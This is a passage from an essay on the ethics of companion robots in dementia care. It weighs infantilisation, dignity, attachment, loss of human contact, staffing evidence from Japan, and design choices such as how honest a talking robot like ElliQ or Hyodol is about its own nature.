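Critics object that giving an adult a toy, or playing along with it, can demean her even if she is happy and knows what she is holding. They call this infantilisation, which *A Minimal Design of a Human Infant Presence*, a paper on the baby robot Hiro, defines as treating someone in a patronising way, or as a parent might treat a very young child. Suppose that Joan had agreed to a robotic cat while she was still well, and that she now knows it is a toy and enjoys it. Nobody has deceived her or gone against her wishes, but an old friend may still wince when a care worker puts the cat on her lap and asks in a sing-song voice whether kitty is sleepy.

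Some older people without dementia make the same objection on their own behalf. For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues interviewed 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city, and showed them short videos of the robots ElliQ, Biscuit (a furry dog) and Vector (a small talking vehicle with blinking eyes). Several people found the robots patronising, though nobody complained of being deceived into thinking that they had feelings. Stephanie, 74, called Vector "a kids' toy" and said, "I might need help, but I don't need that." She also felt insulted on behalf of older people.

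Gwen, who was 89, objected to playing along with Biscuit, the robot dog. Responding to it would have meant pretending to be happy, and she had never liked pretending with people either. Coghlan and colleagues point out that encouraging someone like Gwen to enjoy the make-believe could seem even more patronising. But many of the others liked Biscuit, and some called it "gorgeous", although it looks much more like a child's soft toy than ElliQ does. Whether a robot insults someone evidently depends on more than how much it looks like a toy.

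### Three meanings of dignity

The friend might say that Joan has lost her dignity, but people use that word in conflicting ways. Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014) notes that campaigners for and against assisted dying both appeal to it, and that Steven Pinker called it "a squishy, subjective notion". The bioethicist Macklin argued that it means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. If so, Joan's advance agreement should answer most of the friend's complaint. To explain why it might not, we need to separate three things that people mean by dignity:

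- *A status she cannot lose.* Every human being has an equal worth, whatever their abilities or circumstances. Declarations of human rights appeal to this kind of dignity.
- *How others regard her.* This includes what the philosopher Doris Schroeder calls comportment dignity, which is behaving with the bearing that society expects of an adult.
- *How she regards herself.* The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt's "dignity of identity" is a person's sense of herself as someone with a history, relationships and control over her life. Other people can damage it, and so can illness and old age. She usually experiences the damage as humiliation.

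Nothing, including a robot pet, can take away Joan's status, but people can still fail to treat her as it requires. Sharkey describes a British care home where a hidden camera recorded staff slapping and roughly handling Maria Worroll, a resident with Alzheimer's disease. Giving Joan a robot cat is nothing like that, but staff would disrespect her in a milder way if they handed it to her whenever she asked a question, or talked over her head while she stroked it.

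The cat can more easily change how others regard Joan. In a Canadian study of Paro, a resident happily joined a group session with the seal, but her son found it "embarrassing" or "childish". According to Hung and colleagues, he accepted her choice after the siblings talked it over. His embarrassment alone did her little harm, but it would have been more serious if he had begun to treat her differently. Carmen, one of the Australians, imagined a visitor catching her talking to a robot and deciding that it was "time for her to move on". If a new care worker sees Joan kissing a toy and stops asking what she wants for lunch, Joan has lost some control over her life, whether or not she feels ashamed.

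One remedy is to correct the onlookers, as that family did. Another is to choose an object they are less likely to look down on. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, suggest that a robot seal may seem less demeaning than a doll, because robots interest people and today's older adults didn't have robot seals as children. The point about childhood is weaker for a robotic cat, since many older adults will have had a toy cat.

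Damage to Joan's self-regard is harder to detect. Two women without great need for company might refuse a robot, and two residents in the LOVOT study told Hung and colleagues that such robots were for people who were "more needy". Sharkey and Wood worry more about a neglected person who plays with the seal because there is nothing else to do, and feels humiliated. Self-regard also depends on how others behave. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (2021) uses "social dignity" for the way a person's perceived dignity changes with her experiences of other people.

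The case is less clear if Joan feels no humiliation. Killmister (2020), in *Contours of Dignity*, ties dignity to the standards people hold themselves and others to. Suppose Joan used to think grown women shouldn't cuddle toys. If she no longer thinks so, she violates no standard she now holds, though she may violate one her friend still holds on her behalf. Whether her old standard should count is much the same question as whether Ruth's remark about being fooled should count.

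If Joan feels no shame, and nobody thinks less of her or treats her worse, the friend must be objecting that the carers fail to respect her status. A rough test is whether they would behave the same way towards an adult without dementia. Adults buy the robot dog Aibo for themselves, so offering someone a robot pet need not be an insult. The sing-song voice fails the test, and talking robots could fail it too. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton report in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that worries about patronising or infantilising language were common among 11 older adults and nine family carers who tried a talking Pepper robot.

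### What professionals and the public think

*Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* reports interviews with 20 professionals, mostly doctors and neuropsychologists, in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. The interviews lasted about half an hour and covered many technologies besides robots. The doctor who worried about deceiving people also said that "for me it is all about dignity". This doctor didn't mind a person with dementia having a stuffed toy, but objected to staff presenting Paro as something other than a toy. On this view, a plain toy is more dignified than a robot that passes for an animal. Stephanie, by contrast, was offended by a robot that was too much like a toy.

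Another professional saw no ethical problem and compared the robots to a toy car. Someone could say that the car betrays the small child playing with it, the professional argued, but this doesn't matter as long as the person feels comfortable. This is a fair point about deception, since nobody thinks that giving a child a toy car wrongs the child, but it is a bad answer to the charge of infantilisation because it compares the patient to a small child.

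*The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* analysed interviews with 12 care professionals and 10 managers from eight Irish nursing homes. All of them watched a five-minute video about Paro and the Joy for All cats, but only seven had used a robot pet with residents. The interviewees put residents' wellbeing before worries about deception. Those who had used robot pets were not concerned that residents treated the robots as real. Some of those who hadn't used them thought robot pets might seem infantilising, but only to residents without cognitive difficulties.

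That exception is reasonable if infantilisation is wrong because it humiliates people, since someone with advanced dementia may not notice the slight. It makes less sense if infantilisation is wrong because of how others treat the person, since people with dementia are the most likely to be treated as children. The interviews can't show how many staff hold either view, because the original interviewer asked what helps or hinders homes in adopting robot pets, and the researchers looked for ethical views in the transcripts afterwards. Someone who never mentioned dignity may not have been asked about it.

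For *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) took Paro, a robot dinosaur and the Joy for All cat and dog to an exhibition about technology and human connection in November 2018. Sixty-seven visitors handled the robots and filled in a questionnaire. Their average age was 28. Most had older relatives, and 11 had a relative with dementia. In response to an open question, 40 said they had no concerns about older people using the robots. The visitors then rated seven possible concerns from 1 (not at all a concern) to 7 (very much a concern).

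| | Raised it unprompted | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access because of cost | 0 | 4.72 |
| Use for carers' convenience | 0 | 3.98 |
| Infantilisation | 1 | 3.45 |
| Deception | 4 | 3.44 |
| Less human contact | 7 | 3.06 |
| Injury or harm | 2 | 2.38 |
| Loss of privacy | 1 | 2.17 |

Two more people wrote about dignity, for example that someone might be embarrassed after trying to feed or walk the robot. Bradwell and colleagues conclude that the worries of ethicists are unlikely to stop relatives from using these robots, and 39 of the 67 visitors said they would buy one for an older relative. But the answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Only one person thought of infantilisation unprompted, yet when it appeared on the list, the most common rating was 4, the exact middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which makes concern about carers' convenience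 look slightly higher than it was.)

The survey indicates what young relatives will accept, but it is poor evidence of whether a robot demeans anyone. The visitors had just enjoyed playing with the robots and were thinking about someone else's old age, whereas the Australians were picturing their own lives, and several were furious. There were only 16 Australians and they had seen only videos, so their anger doesn't show how common the feeling is, but it does show that younger people can't be relied on to anticipate it.

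### Whether a robot can support dignity

Koh and colleagues used the capability approach to defend robot pets, and it can also be used to answer the charge of indignity. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, emotional attachment and affiliation, which is being able to live with and relate to other people. She thinks that a life with dignity requires a minimum level of all ten, and that people with dementia are entitled to the extra help they need to reach it. A capability is a real opportunity that a person may choose not to use. For example, someone who is fasting is able to eat, while someone who is starving is not.

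Sharkey and Wood suggest that the robot seal Paro may increase a person's capability for affiliation, because dementia can leave her with few ways to start a conversation and the robot gives her something to talk about. They repeat a story from Shibata, Paro's inventor, about a woman who had not spoken for over a year. She pulled the seal towards her, stroked it, and began to talk about the farm where she grew up. An Irish care worker described a resident with very little language who would answer "yeah, good" if someone asked how the cat was feeling, but might not answer any other question.

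These are anecdotes, and Shibata has a stake in the robot. Residents in the large Australian trial talked more, but they were left alone with Paro and were presumably talking mostly to it, so the trial offers little evidence that a robot pet increases conversation with other people. That probably depends on whether anyone joins in.

A robot pet may also restore a caring role. Other people wash Joan, bring her meals and steer her away from the door. With the robot cat, she is the one who asks whether somebody has eaten, which is not usually a child's role in a family. A critic could answer that children also play at being parents, and that pretend responsibility is what adults give a child. One Irish manager saw a man take on real responsibility when he shared half a banana with a wild cat. The manager said the man had connected with nobody else and would not have connected with a robot.

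Staff can't easily support a resident's role as a carer when it is based on a mistaken belief about the robot. In another Irish home, a resident kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot cat. She couldn't walk safely alone, so staff stopped her, and she became irritated. If someone had walked to the kitchen with her, she could have acted as a carer, but this would also have confirmed her belief that the cat drinks milk.

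The critics' objection also has a basis in Nussbaum's list, where affiliation includes "the social bases of self-respect and nonhumiliation". Sharkey and Wood accept that a robot pet could damage these, but they think the likely benefits can justify the risk. Nussbaum's own view complicates this, because she denies that more of one capability can make up for too little of another. She does allow that when people can't have every capability, some take priority because they make others possible, and that some losses affect the rest of a person's life. Conversation is a good example of such a capability, and humiliation is a good example of such a loss. Her approach therefore gives us reason to look for both in Joan's case, but it doesn't settle the case.

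If the robot cat is the only thing on offer in the afternoon, Joan is more like someone who is starving than someone who has chosen to fast. Her contentment wouldn't show that the home supports her dignity, because people in restricted circumstances often learn to want only what they can get. A home that also offers her music, a walk and company has a much better claim to be supporting her dignity when she picks the cat. The researchers who developed Hiro cite a similar defence of doll therapy, that it can respect people with dementia if they have a choice about using the doll.

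The list also fails to distinguish real care and company from imitations, as Sharkey points out. A robot could address Joan politely, but perhaps only people's behaviour affects her sense of rank. Sparrow argues in *Robots in aged care* that relying on robots can deprive older people of social recognition and fails to respect them if other people's design choices determine their options.

### Whether staff are good judges

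Much of the evidence that robot pets don't demean residents comes from people who benefit when residents are calm. One Irish care worker, who had not used a robot pet, expected it to make people comfortable, adding that "once they're comfortable, your work's easier". Another liked that "robot cuddly toy therapy" needs little organising compared with painting or baking. Staff also used the pets to persuade residents to get out of bed or take their medicine.

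The staff can be right even though they benefit, because a calmer afternoon is usually better for Joan as well. They also care about residents' enjoyment. In *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, the original analysis of the Irish interviews, they describe their satisfaction at seeing residents laugh. But self-interest and kindness both make staff more likely to notice when a resident smiles than when she feels slighted. A humiliated resident may go quiet, and a busy care worker may well record that as a success. The visitors in Bradwell's survey were more worried by the use of robots for carers' convenience than by infantilisation or deception. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for good care* similarly opposes using robots merely to maximise efficiency, or against the will of the people who receive care.

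Experience seems to reduce staff's doubts. The Irish staff who had used robot pets were less worried than those who hadn't, and one participant recalled that colleagues who were sceptical about dolls came to accept them after seeing their effect on residents. Staff may have learned that residents don't feel belittled, or they may have got used to something that would still shock a visitor. Staff in the homes that bought robots may also have had fewer doubts to begin with. A study would need to question the same staff before and after a robot arrived, and have an outsider watch how they speak to residents, to tell these explanations apart.

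Staff know things that an outsider doesn't, such as whether a resident's silence is normal for her. They are better judges of whether she enjoys the cat than of whether they are talking down to her. Relatives can more easily notice when staff talk down to her, although the son in the Canadian study mistook his own embarrassment for his mother's interests. The resident herself can best say whether she feels humiliated, for as long as she is able to. When Joan turns the cat over and remarks that it is heavy for a toy, a care worker could ask whether she minds having a toy.

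## Attachment, dependence and loss of human contact

If Joan says she doesn't mind having a toy, she will probably keep the cat, and in a few months she may not want to be without it. Her attachment could hurt her if the cat breaks or somebody takes it away. She might also come to prefer the cat to people. And her son and the care home staff might spend less time with her because the cat seems to keep her company, even if she would much rather be with them.

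### When the robot stops or leaves

Wei Qi Koh, who led the review of low-cost robot pets described earlier, says in AusDoc's *'Are we deliberately deceiving patients?'* that when some robots ran out of battery, "people thought they were dead". The remark doesn't indicate how often this happens, but it is plausible, because a resident in another study thought an unresponsive robot dog was dead. A flat battery could be especially cruel for Joan, who could go through the real Monty's death again and might spend an evening in tears before someone replaced the robot cat's batteries.

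In their review, Koh and colleagues found that some people with dementia formed strong bonds with their Joy for All cat or dog. Where residents shared the robots, some were jealous and reluctant to let others have a turn. One man asked for a cage and collar for his robot, worried about its care, and grew frustrated with a responsibility he didn't have. Others turned the robot down because they didn't want to look after a cat.

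Some reactions were hostile or fearful from the start. A few people became agitated at the robot, and some tried to harm it. Its sounds disturbed one person with active psychosis. Some people were upset when the robotic cat rolled onto its back, because they thought it was falling. The review doesn't show how common these reactions are. Koh and colleagues rated most of the nine publications as poor to fair in quality, and three of them come from one team in Wales and may describe some of the same people.

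Staff tend to treat attachment as something to manage. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* reports that a resident in one Irish home became so possessive of a robot that she wouldn't let anyone else hold it, and the home tried to get more robots. In a few homes, staff discussed as a team how robots were disrupting residents' daily routines, then weaned those residents off them.

A care home may not be able to get the benefits of a companion robot without residents becoming attached to it. *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia* (Shoesmith et al., 2024), a study on hospital dementia wards, lists feeling attached to the seal and seeing it as a living being among the ways it may help patients. If this is right, some of the residents who benefit most from a robot also stand to lose the most when it is no longer there.

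It is less clear how much people suffer when they lose a companion robot. In the large Australian trial, residents differed little five weeks after losing the robotic seal from those who had never had one. This is mildly reassuring, but they had only had the seal for 45 minutes a week. Someone who has kept a robotic cat on her lap all day for a year might take its loss much harder.

A better test would give people a robot for a long time, remove it and then return it. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* describes a study that did this with Kabochan, a companion robot, in care facilities for people with dementia. Residents had the robot for eight weeks, went without it for eight, and then had it back for another eight. But the study did not report the residents' impressions of the robot, which would have helped show whether anyone missed it.

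*Living with a robot at home* describes two Canadian residents who reacted differently when researchers removed a robot they had used for virtual visits. One said, "I have a friend and he left," and missed seeing people through the robot. The other had also enjoyed virtual visits with his family, but expected his life to go on as before because he could ring them from the phone beside his bed. The first resident had lost a way of seeing people as well as a robot, so another way to make video calls might have helped with part of the loss.

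### When a company ends support

A robotic cat needs only batteries, so it can keep working after its maker loses interest in it. While shops still sell the same model, a family or care home can also replace it, as the Swedish home did three times with one resident's dog. But if a talking robot depends on a company's computers for its conversation, every user can lose their companion on the same day when the company closes or drops the product. Another company's robot might converse just as well, but it would not know the names and stories that the user had told the old one.

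Sony's early Aibo robot dogs are a well-known example of companion robots that went out of use gradually. Sony stopped repairing them in 2014, eight years after production ended. After that, a dog with a worn-out joint usually needed parts from another Aibo. Former Sony engineers did the repairs, and a Buddhist temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, held funerals for the dogs that supplied the parts.

These owners presumably knew that their dogs were machines, so people can grieve for a robot without any false belief about what it is. Dementia adds a difficulty, because the person may forget why the robot has gone quiet. Joan might ask every afternoon, and each time a care worker would have to choose between the truth and a comforting story.

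### Whether people come to prefer the robot

Sparrow and Sparrow doubted that robots could compete with people for anyone's affection (*In the hands of machines?*, 2006). Friends and real pets have needs of their own, so they make unpredictable and often inconvenient demands, which the Sparrows thought was much of what makes them interesting. A robot that never demands anything will therefore be boring, but one that cannot be paused or switched off loses its main advantage over a real pet. They wrote that no robot of the time could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, and suspected that many Aibo robot dogs were lying in cupboards.

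Some residents get bored with robot pets, as Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019) report in *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents*. But the Sparrows' standard of a normal adult is a poor guide to how people with dementia respond. Someone who forgets that a robot pet purred yesterday may enjoy the purring as if it were new, and someone who finds human faces confusing, as Holly did in the LOVOT sessions, may like a companion that needs little from them.

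*Robot companion cats for people at home with dementia* (Pike, Picking and Cunningham, 2021) describes a study that offered a Joy for All robotic cat to 12 people who lived at home and had dementia or symptoms of it. The researchers recruited them through local media near Wrexham in Wales. Four people, all with early symptoms but no diagnosis, rejected the cat. One of them found it "spooky" and preferred her teddies, which were "much more of a comfort". Two other participants died and one went into hospital. The researchers interviewed the remaining five, or their families, two weeks after the cat arrived and again at three months.

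For most of the five, the robot cat seemed to bring people closer. One woman with severe symptoms had almost completely withdrawn from her husband and family, and often called out in the evenings. She crooned to the cat when it meowed, and her granddaughter said "the cat reaches her where we can't always". Visiting carers jumped when it moved, then talked to her about it.

Another woman greeted the cat with "Where have you been?" Her family said it had given her a purpose. She talked more with them and even remembered a visit from relatives the previous week. Before she had the cat, a clinical assessment suggested that she might need to move into residential care. A later assessment found her so much better that she could stay where she was. Her family credited the cat, but dementia symptoms can fluctuate, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due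 to the cat.

The case closest to the worry about losing human contact is a woman who lived alone and used to telephone her daughter all evening. She was settled with her robot cat, and her daughter said the calls had become "less of a bother". The daughter had picked a ginger robot because it looked like her mother's real cat, which her mother used to let out and then wander the streets looking for. The daughter was pleased that her mother now "has someone with her all the time".

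The fall in phone calls could be good or bad. If the mother rang because she was frightened, fewer calls may mean that she was afraid less often, and her daughter may have had more patience for the calls that remained. But if those calls were her main company, a robot that can't answer has replaced part of a relationship. Pike and colleagues count the change as a benefit, but they did not record how often the daughter rang or visited, so we can't tell whether she saw more or less of her mother once her evenings were quieter.

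The study also provides little evidence about people who might regret having a robot. The researchers did not interview those who rejected the cat, and relied heavily on relatives, who had their own reasons to welcome a calmer household. The researchers let people keep the cats afterwards because taking them away might have been distressing, so the study couldn't show how dependent anyone had become.

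A robot that holds a conversation competes with people more directly than a cat does. In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that gets its replies from a language model. In London, 17 older people living in the community tried it in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia, had one at home for a week and then gave interviews.

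Participants in both countries thought such a robot could help lonely people. They felt it had a social presence, but its conversation lacked depth and didn't always fit what they had said. They also wanted it to respond faster, take turns better and be easier to control. Some worried about privacy, who would have access to such robots, and the robot becoming a substitute for human contact. Satake and colleagues conclude that such a robot may be acceptable as "low-intensity support".

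The study examined whether people would accept the robot but did not test whether it made them less lonely. It also lasted only a week, which is too short to find out whether anyone would come to prefer the robot to people. The complaints about slow replies and shallow conversation may not last, since better models could fix both. A robot without those faults would be more useful to a lonely person, who would also be more likely to talk to it instead of phoning someone.

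*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a longer study in which 30 older adults living alone had an AI care robot for two months, while 30 others formed a control group. The robot group improved more on measures of both social isolation and loneliness. This counts against the idea that a robot quickly makes people withdraw, though two months is short and people with dementia may respond differently.

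### The argument that robots will replace people

The Sparrows were more worried about the people around the older person. They pointed out that a home can use the labour a robot saves either to let the same staff give residents more attention or to look after the same residents with fewer staff. Few people would object to the first, but the Sparrows suspected that robots would "inevitably" lead to the second, whatever their designers intended.

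Their reason is economic. In Australian homes for people with high care needs, staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs. Homes had few ways to raise more money from subsidies and fees, so they had to hold down spending. A manager who buys a machine that does some of a care worker's job will therefore be tempted to employ fewer care workers. The Sparrows thought this pressure applied to charities as well as to for-profit companies.

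The argument also depends on how older people get company. For many frail people, the only regular human contact is with whoever washes, dresses and feeds them or cleans their room. Older Australians who lived alone spent over 79 per cent of their waking time by themselves. Replacing the cleaner with a robot vacuum therefore removes a conversation and a little control, because a person who tells a cleaner where to put a chair has her wishes respected by somebody. The Sparrows would allow robots to help staff lift people or carry trays if nobody cut staff or hours as a result, but they doubted that this condition would hold.

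They also doubted that robots would save money. Care workers are badly paid and cover their own food, travel and recovery from illness out of their wages, whereas a home has to pay for a robot's maintenance. This doubt somewhat weakens their own prediction, because managers would have no financial reason to replace workers with robots that cost more. Their argument is best read as the claim that homes will use robots to cut human contact if robots become good and cheap enough to do care work.

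### What has happened to staffing

Japan is a good place to study how care robots affect staffing, because its government has subsidised them since 2015. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, about a quarter of which had at least one robot. Comparing homes with and without robots wouldn't isolate the robots' effect, because homes that struggle to find staff may be more likely to buy them. The researchers therefore relied on differences between prefectures in how many robots per nursing home they planned to subsidise. If the subsidies affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, staffing differences associated with the subsidies can be attributed to the robots.

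By this method, having robots led to 28 per cent more care workers, or about 12 more in an average home of 42, and 39 per cent more nurses. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Many homes could legally have employed fewer people, since regulations require one care worker or nurse for every three residents and the average home had more than twice as many. These results count against the claim that robots inevitably replace staff.

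The growth in staff doesn't show that residents had more human contact. It was all among non-regular workers, who are often part-time, and the survey did not record hours. A home that replaced three full-time workers with six half-time ones would have three more staff, but its residents would get no more staff time and would have more people to get to know. The title of Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* is therefore stronger than this study can support. All the homes were also non-profit, so they may have been slower to cut staff than a company would be.

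Some of the same researchers found better evidence about contact by following nursing homes over time. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report that care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks as robots took over certain tasks, an outcome the Sparrows thought it naive to expect. Homes with robots also used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure sores.

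But very little of this evidence concerns companion robots. Most of the robots in the 2017 survey monitored residents for falls or helped to lift and move them. Only 2.8 per cent of the homes, about 24, had communication robots, which are meant to comfort and interact with residents. A machine that lifts Joan out of bed may leave a care worker with time and energy to sit with her, but a robotic cat may give the care worker a reason to think she doesn't need the company.

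Accounts of individual Japanese care homes suggest that some robots were not good enough to replace anyone. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that the robots at one facility, Shin-tomi, had not reduced staff costs or working hours. The anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork at another home, which tried three robots, including Paro. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, says one of Wright's main findings was that the robots were more trouble than they were worth to staff and did little for residents unless staff joined in. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, adds that the robots increased the workload, undermined the most meaningful parts of the job, and were eventually returned. From the book's portrayal of the residents, Hundt thinks Paro may have worked better than Wright and the staff believed.

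The Sparrows' doubts about cost do not apply to the Joy for All robotic cat, which costs roughly what a Japanese care worker earned in 12 hours in 2017. The cat can't wash or feed anyone, so no manager can cancel a shift because of it. But it can replace unscheduled company, such as ten minutes spent sitting on the end of someone's bed, and a count of staff would not show that loss. One Irish interviewee in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* said that staff can't always be with residents, and that a robot might "complement the whole feeling of a presence".

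A care home quoted by the University of Plymouth said that its robot pets mattered even more in 2020, when the pandemic kept visitors out. The robots could not reduce visits that were already banned. The risk is that a home that managed with robots in an emergency later comes to see them as enough company for residents.

### Robots as a reason to talk

However, researchers often find that robot pets prompt conversations between people. In most of the publications that Koh and colleagues reviewed, the robots gave people something to discuss with staff, relatives or other residents. Older people without dementia also met people by taking their robots out in public.

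A robot can prompt conversation between people only if someone else is there, and in research someone often is. Felding and colleagues write that during their fieldwork in the Danish nursing home, the researcher and the robot dog merged into a single figure, "the woman with the dog". Residents met the dog together with a friendly visitor who had time to talk. It might have prompted far fewer conversations if it had been left alone on a chair.

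A robot could increase conversation during visits and still lead to fewer visits. Joan's son may find it much easier to sit with her now that they can talk about Monty, but he may still come only on Sundays because he no longer pictures her shouting at the front door. To find out whether a robot increases or reduces contact overall, researchers would need to count visits, calls and minutes of staff company before and after it arrives. A care home could start by counting the visits in its visitors' book.

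### Comfort and dependence

Relying on something for comfort is not usually a problem. Many people can't sleep without the radio on, for example. According to *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, the Irish staff did not see attachment to a robot as a problem unless it harmed the resident's wellbeing. Carers take a similar view of doll therapy, where attachment can meet a need for safety.

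This is a sensible test for visible harm. If Joan misses lunch to sit with the cat, or panics whenever it is out of sight, she depends on it in a way that makes her life worse. A small remedy may still be enough, such as bringing the cat to lunch or keeping a spare for when it breaks. If not, staff can gradually reduce her time with it, as some of the Irish homes did, and fill that time with something else she enjoys.

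The test is worse at detecting harm that doesn't show. Joan can't miss a walk that nobody offered her, and she may not remember that her son used to come on Wednesdays. She could seem content with the cat while people spent less time with her. So as well as watching how she behaves with the cat, her son should check his diary to see whether he has visited less since he bought it.

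## Design and rules that reduce the need to deceive

Some of the lies people tell Joan result from the design of her robot cat. It looks and purrs like a real one, so she asks whether anyone has fed it, and a care worker has to answer. A different object, or a different way of presenting this one, might comfort her almost as well and lead to fewer awkward questions.

### Introductions, shapes and surfaces

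The cheapest option is to introduce the cat as a robot, as Koh and colleagues advise, because this needs no new equipment. Joan can still call the cat Monty. But staff may have to repeat the explanation, and she may enjoy the cat less each time. *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics* (Dosso, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also points out that older people can get angry or irritated when they forget what a robot is for. So it is probably best to explain the purpose too, for example by telling Joan that this is a toy cat with a motor and that some people find it soothing to stroke.

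Makers can also avoid the shape of a familiar pet. Paro's makers did this to keep expectations low, not to be honest. Carli suggests in *Social robotics and deception* that these low expectations help a fairly unsophisticated machine to affect people's emotions. A robot shaped like an unfamiliar animal may even be harder to tell from a real one. The old man on Norwegian television was convinced that Paro was real, and while Joan knows that a cat should get up and walk, she may have no idea how a seal behaves on somebody's lap. But she is unlikely to take a seal for Monty, so she would avoid the most personal part of her mistake. She would also lose a reminder of him, which may be much of what she enjoys.

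Designing a robot to resemble no particular animal further reduces the need to deceive. Many residents of the Canadian care home enjoyed LOVOT, which has this kind of design. But Judy, who had no cognitive impairment, still thought it remembered her, so an unusual shape does not prevent false beliefs about what a robot knows or feels.

Visible machinery could remind Joan that the cat is a robot without anyone having to tell her. One family carer told Dosso and colleagues that something "with wires very rigid looking" would not appeal to a person with dementia, though this is one carer's guess and wires are an extreme case. A maker could keep the fur and put a clear panel over the motor on the cat's belly, where Joan already looks when she turns it over. Even this might not work, since one resident called herself "Mama" when talking to a hard plastic robot.

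A home could also try an ordinary soft toy before a robot, since a plush seal had much of Paro's calming effect in the large Australian trial. Some residents might still think the toy was alive, just as the Swedish resident thought a robot cat was alive even though it was permanently switched off.

### What a talking robot could say about itself

A talking robot can correct mistakes about itself, or encourage them. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort designs into four levels by how human the machine claims to be:

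- *Level 0:* it has no deliberately humanlike features.
- *Level 1:* it has some, but reminds people that it is "just a robot".
- *Level 2:* it talks as if it had intentions of its own, and doesn't correct people who believe this.
- *Level 3:* it claims feelings, beliefs or a lasting self.

Babel and colleagues propose making level 1 the standard for most uses and allowing level 3 only when absolutely necessary, as in a life-or-death situation. The Korean doll Hyodol breaks this rule whenever it tells its owner that it waited for her all day.

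They acknowledge research that casts doubt on whether such an open robot can work as a companion. Constant reminders that it is a machine would be tiresome, but a designer can drop the false claims without adding such reminders. Hyodol could greet its owner with "Grandma, you're home! How was the market?", which is friendly and doesn't imply that the doll missed her.

Hyodol's maker was trying to make people feel needed, which a robot can do without deceiving them. A doll can't eat a snack, but a robot with a rechargeable battery does need charging. If it asked its owner to plug it in every night, she would have something to look after, and the need would be real.

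An honest reply to "Do you love me?" is hard to write. The robot could say that it is a machine and can't love anyone, but that it can keep the person company. Someone who asks every evening might find that answer painful each time.

### Planning how the robot will leave

Koh now leads a University of Queensland team that is developing an ethical framework for robot pets, lifelike dolls and virtual reality in dementia care. The team has held interviews and focus groups with people with dementia, their families and aged care workers. Inside Ageing's *Robotic pets spark debate in dementia care* reports the main principles so far: put residents' happiness first, keep them in control, support "alternative realities" without deception, and use technology to add to human care. Koh also wants care homes to consider who a device suits, get the right consents and plan how to phase it out. The framework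 is unfinished, and the team planned to present its first findings in June 2026 and then seek agreement among the groups involved.

The principle about alternative realities will be the hardest to apply. A care worker can often join Joan in her reality without stating anything false. But if Joan asks outright whether the cat is alive, the care worker may have to choose between supporting her reality and being honest.

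Planning the withdrawal is easier. Before Joan gets the cat, her son and the staff could write down what would make them take it away, such as missed meals, and what they would offer her instead. If staff have always called the cat a robot, they can truthfully say when it has broken, without the further lie they would need to explain its absence if they had called it real.

### The documents behind ElliQ

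ElliQ, the talking companion that looks like a table lamp, is a useful test of how far a company can go in promising honesty. In *Building a companion*, a preprint from the Hastings Center for Bioethics, Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) analysed three documents from ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics: a public code of ethics, which the company's founder began in 2016, before there was a product; a 2024 article by the chief executive, Dor Skuler; and an unpublished description of the robot's character.

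Under the code, authenticity means that the robot is open about what it is. ElliQ must never pass itself off as human or try to deceive users about its nature, and must be clear about what it knows and can do. If a user starts treating it as a person, it is supposed to remind them that it is a robot. Skuler thinks developers are wrong to aim to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. ElliQ's faceless, lamp-like shape fits this approach. The code still allows humanlike conversation within these limits, and Berlinger and colleagues themselves call the robot "she".

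However, a robot can say it is a robot and still claim to care. The promise to be clear about its limits should rule out that claim, but a lonely user could easily find it in the company's advertising, which describes ElliQ as expressing compassion. ElliQ is also hard to place on the scale proposed by Babel and colleagues, because a robot could give a level 1 reminder and make a level 3 claim in the same conversation.

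Under the heading "Human Connection First", the code commits ElliQ to strengthening relationships between people. For example, it might suggest phoning a relative. ElliQ limits how often it starts an interaction each day to guard against overdependence. The company also promises not to use the relationship to sell users more products. To avoid paternalism, ElliQ asks the user about any goal a carer suggests and starts encouraging it only if the user agrees.

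The code limits how often the robot starts a conversation, though it gives no number, and it doesn't limit the user. Someone could still talk to ElliQ all day. Berlinger and colleagues go further in their own recommendations, advising developers to limit the time users spend with such robots. That would be a stronger protection, but a robot that stopped talking at four o'clock would be hard on someone with nobody else to call, and would override her wishes.

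These documents are good evidence of what the company says it is trying to do, but they can't show whether ElliQ does it. Berlinger and colleagues did not analyse conversations or interview users, so we don't learn how often the robot corrects a confused person, whether the person believes it, or whether anyone makes the phone calls it suggests. The paper is also partly the company's account of itself, because Skuler and another employee are among its seven authors, which it discloses, and two of the seven wrote or contributed to the documents. Outsiders can't check the description of ElliQ's character, which sets out what the robot would never say or do.

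The company could provide better evidence by letting independent researchers read, with users' permission, a sample of conversations in which someone seemed to mistake ElliQ for a person. Even good results might not apply to Joan, because ElliQ was designed for older people who live alone, not for people with dementia.

### A British principle and its wording

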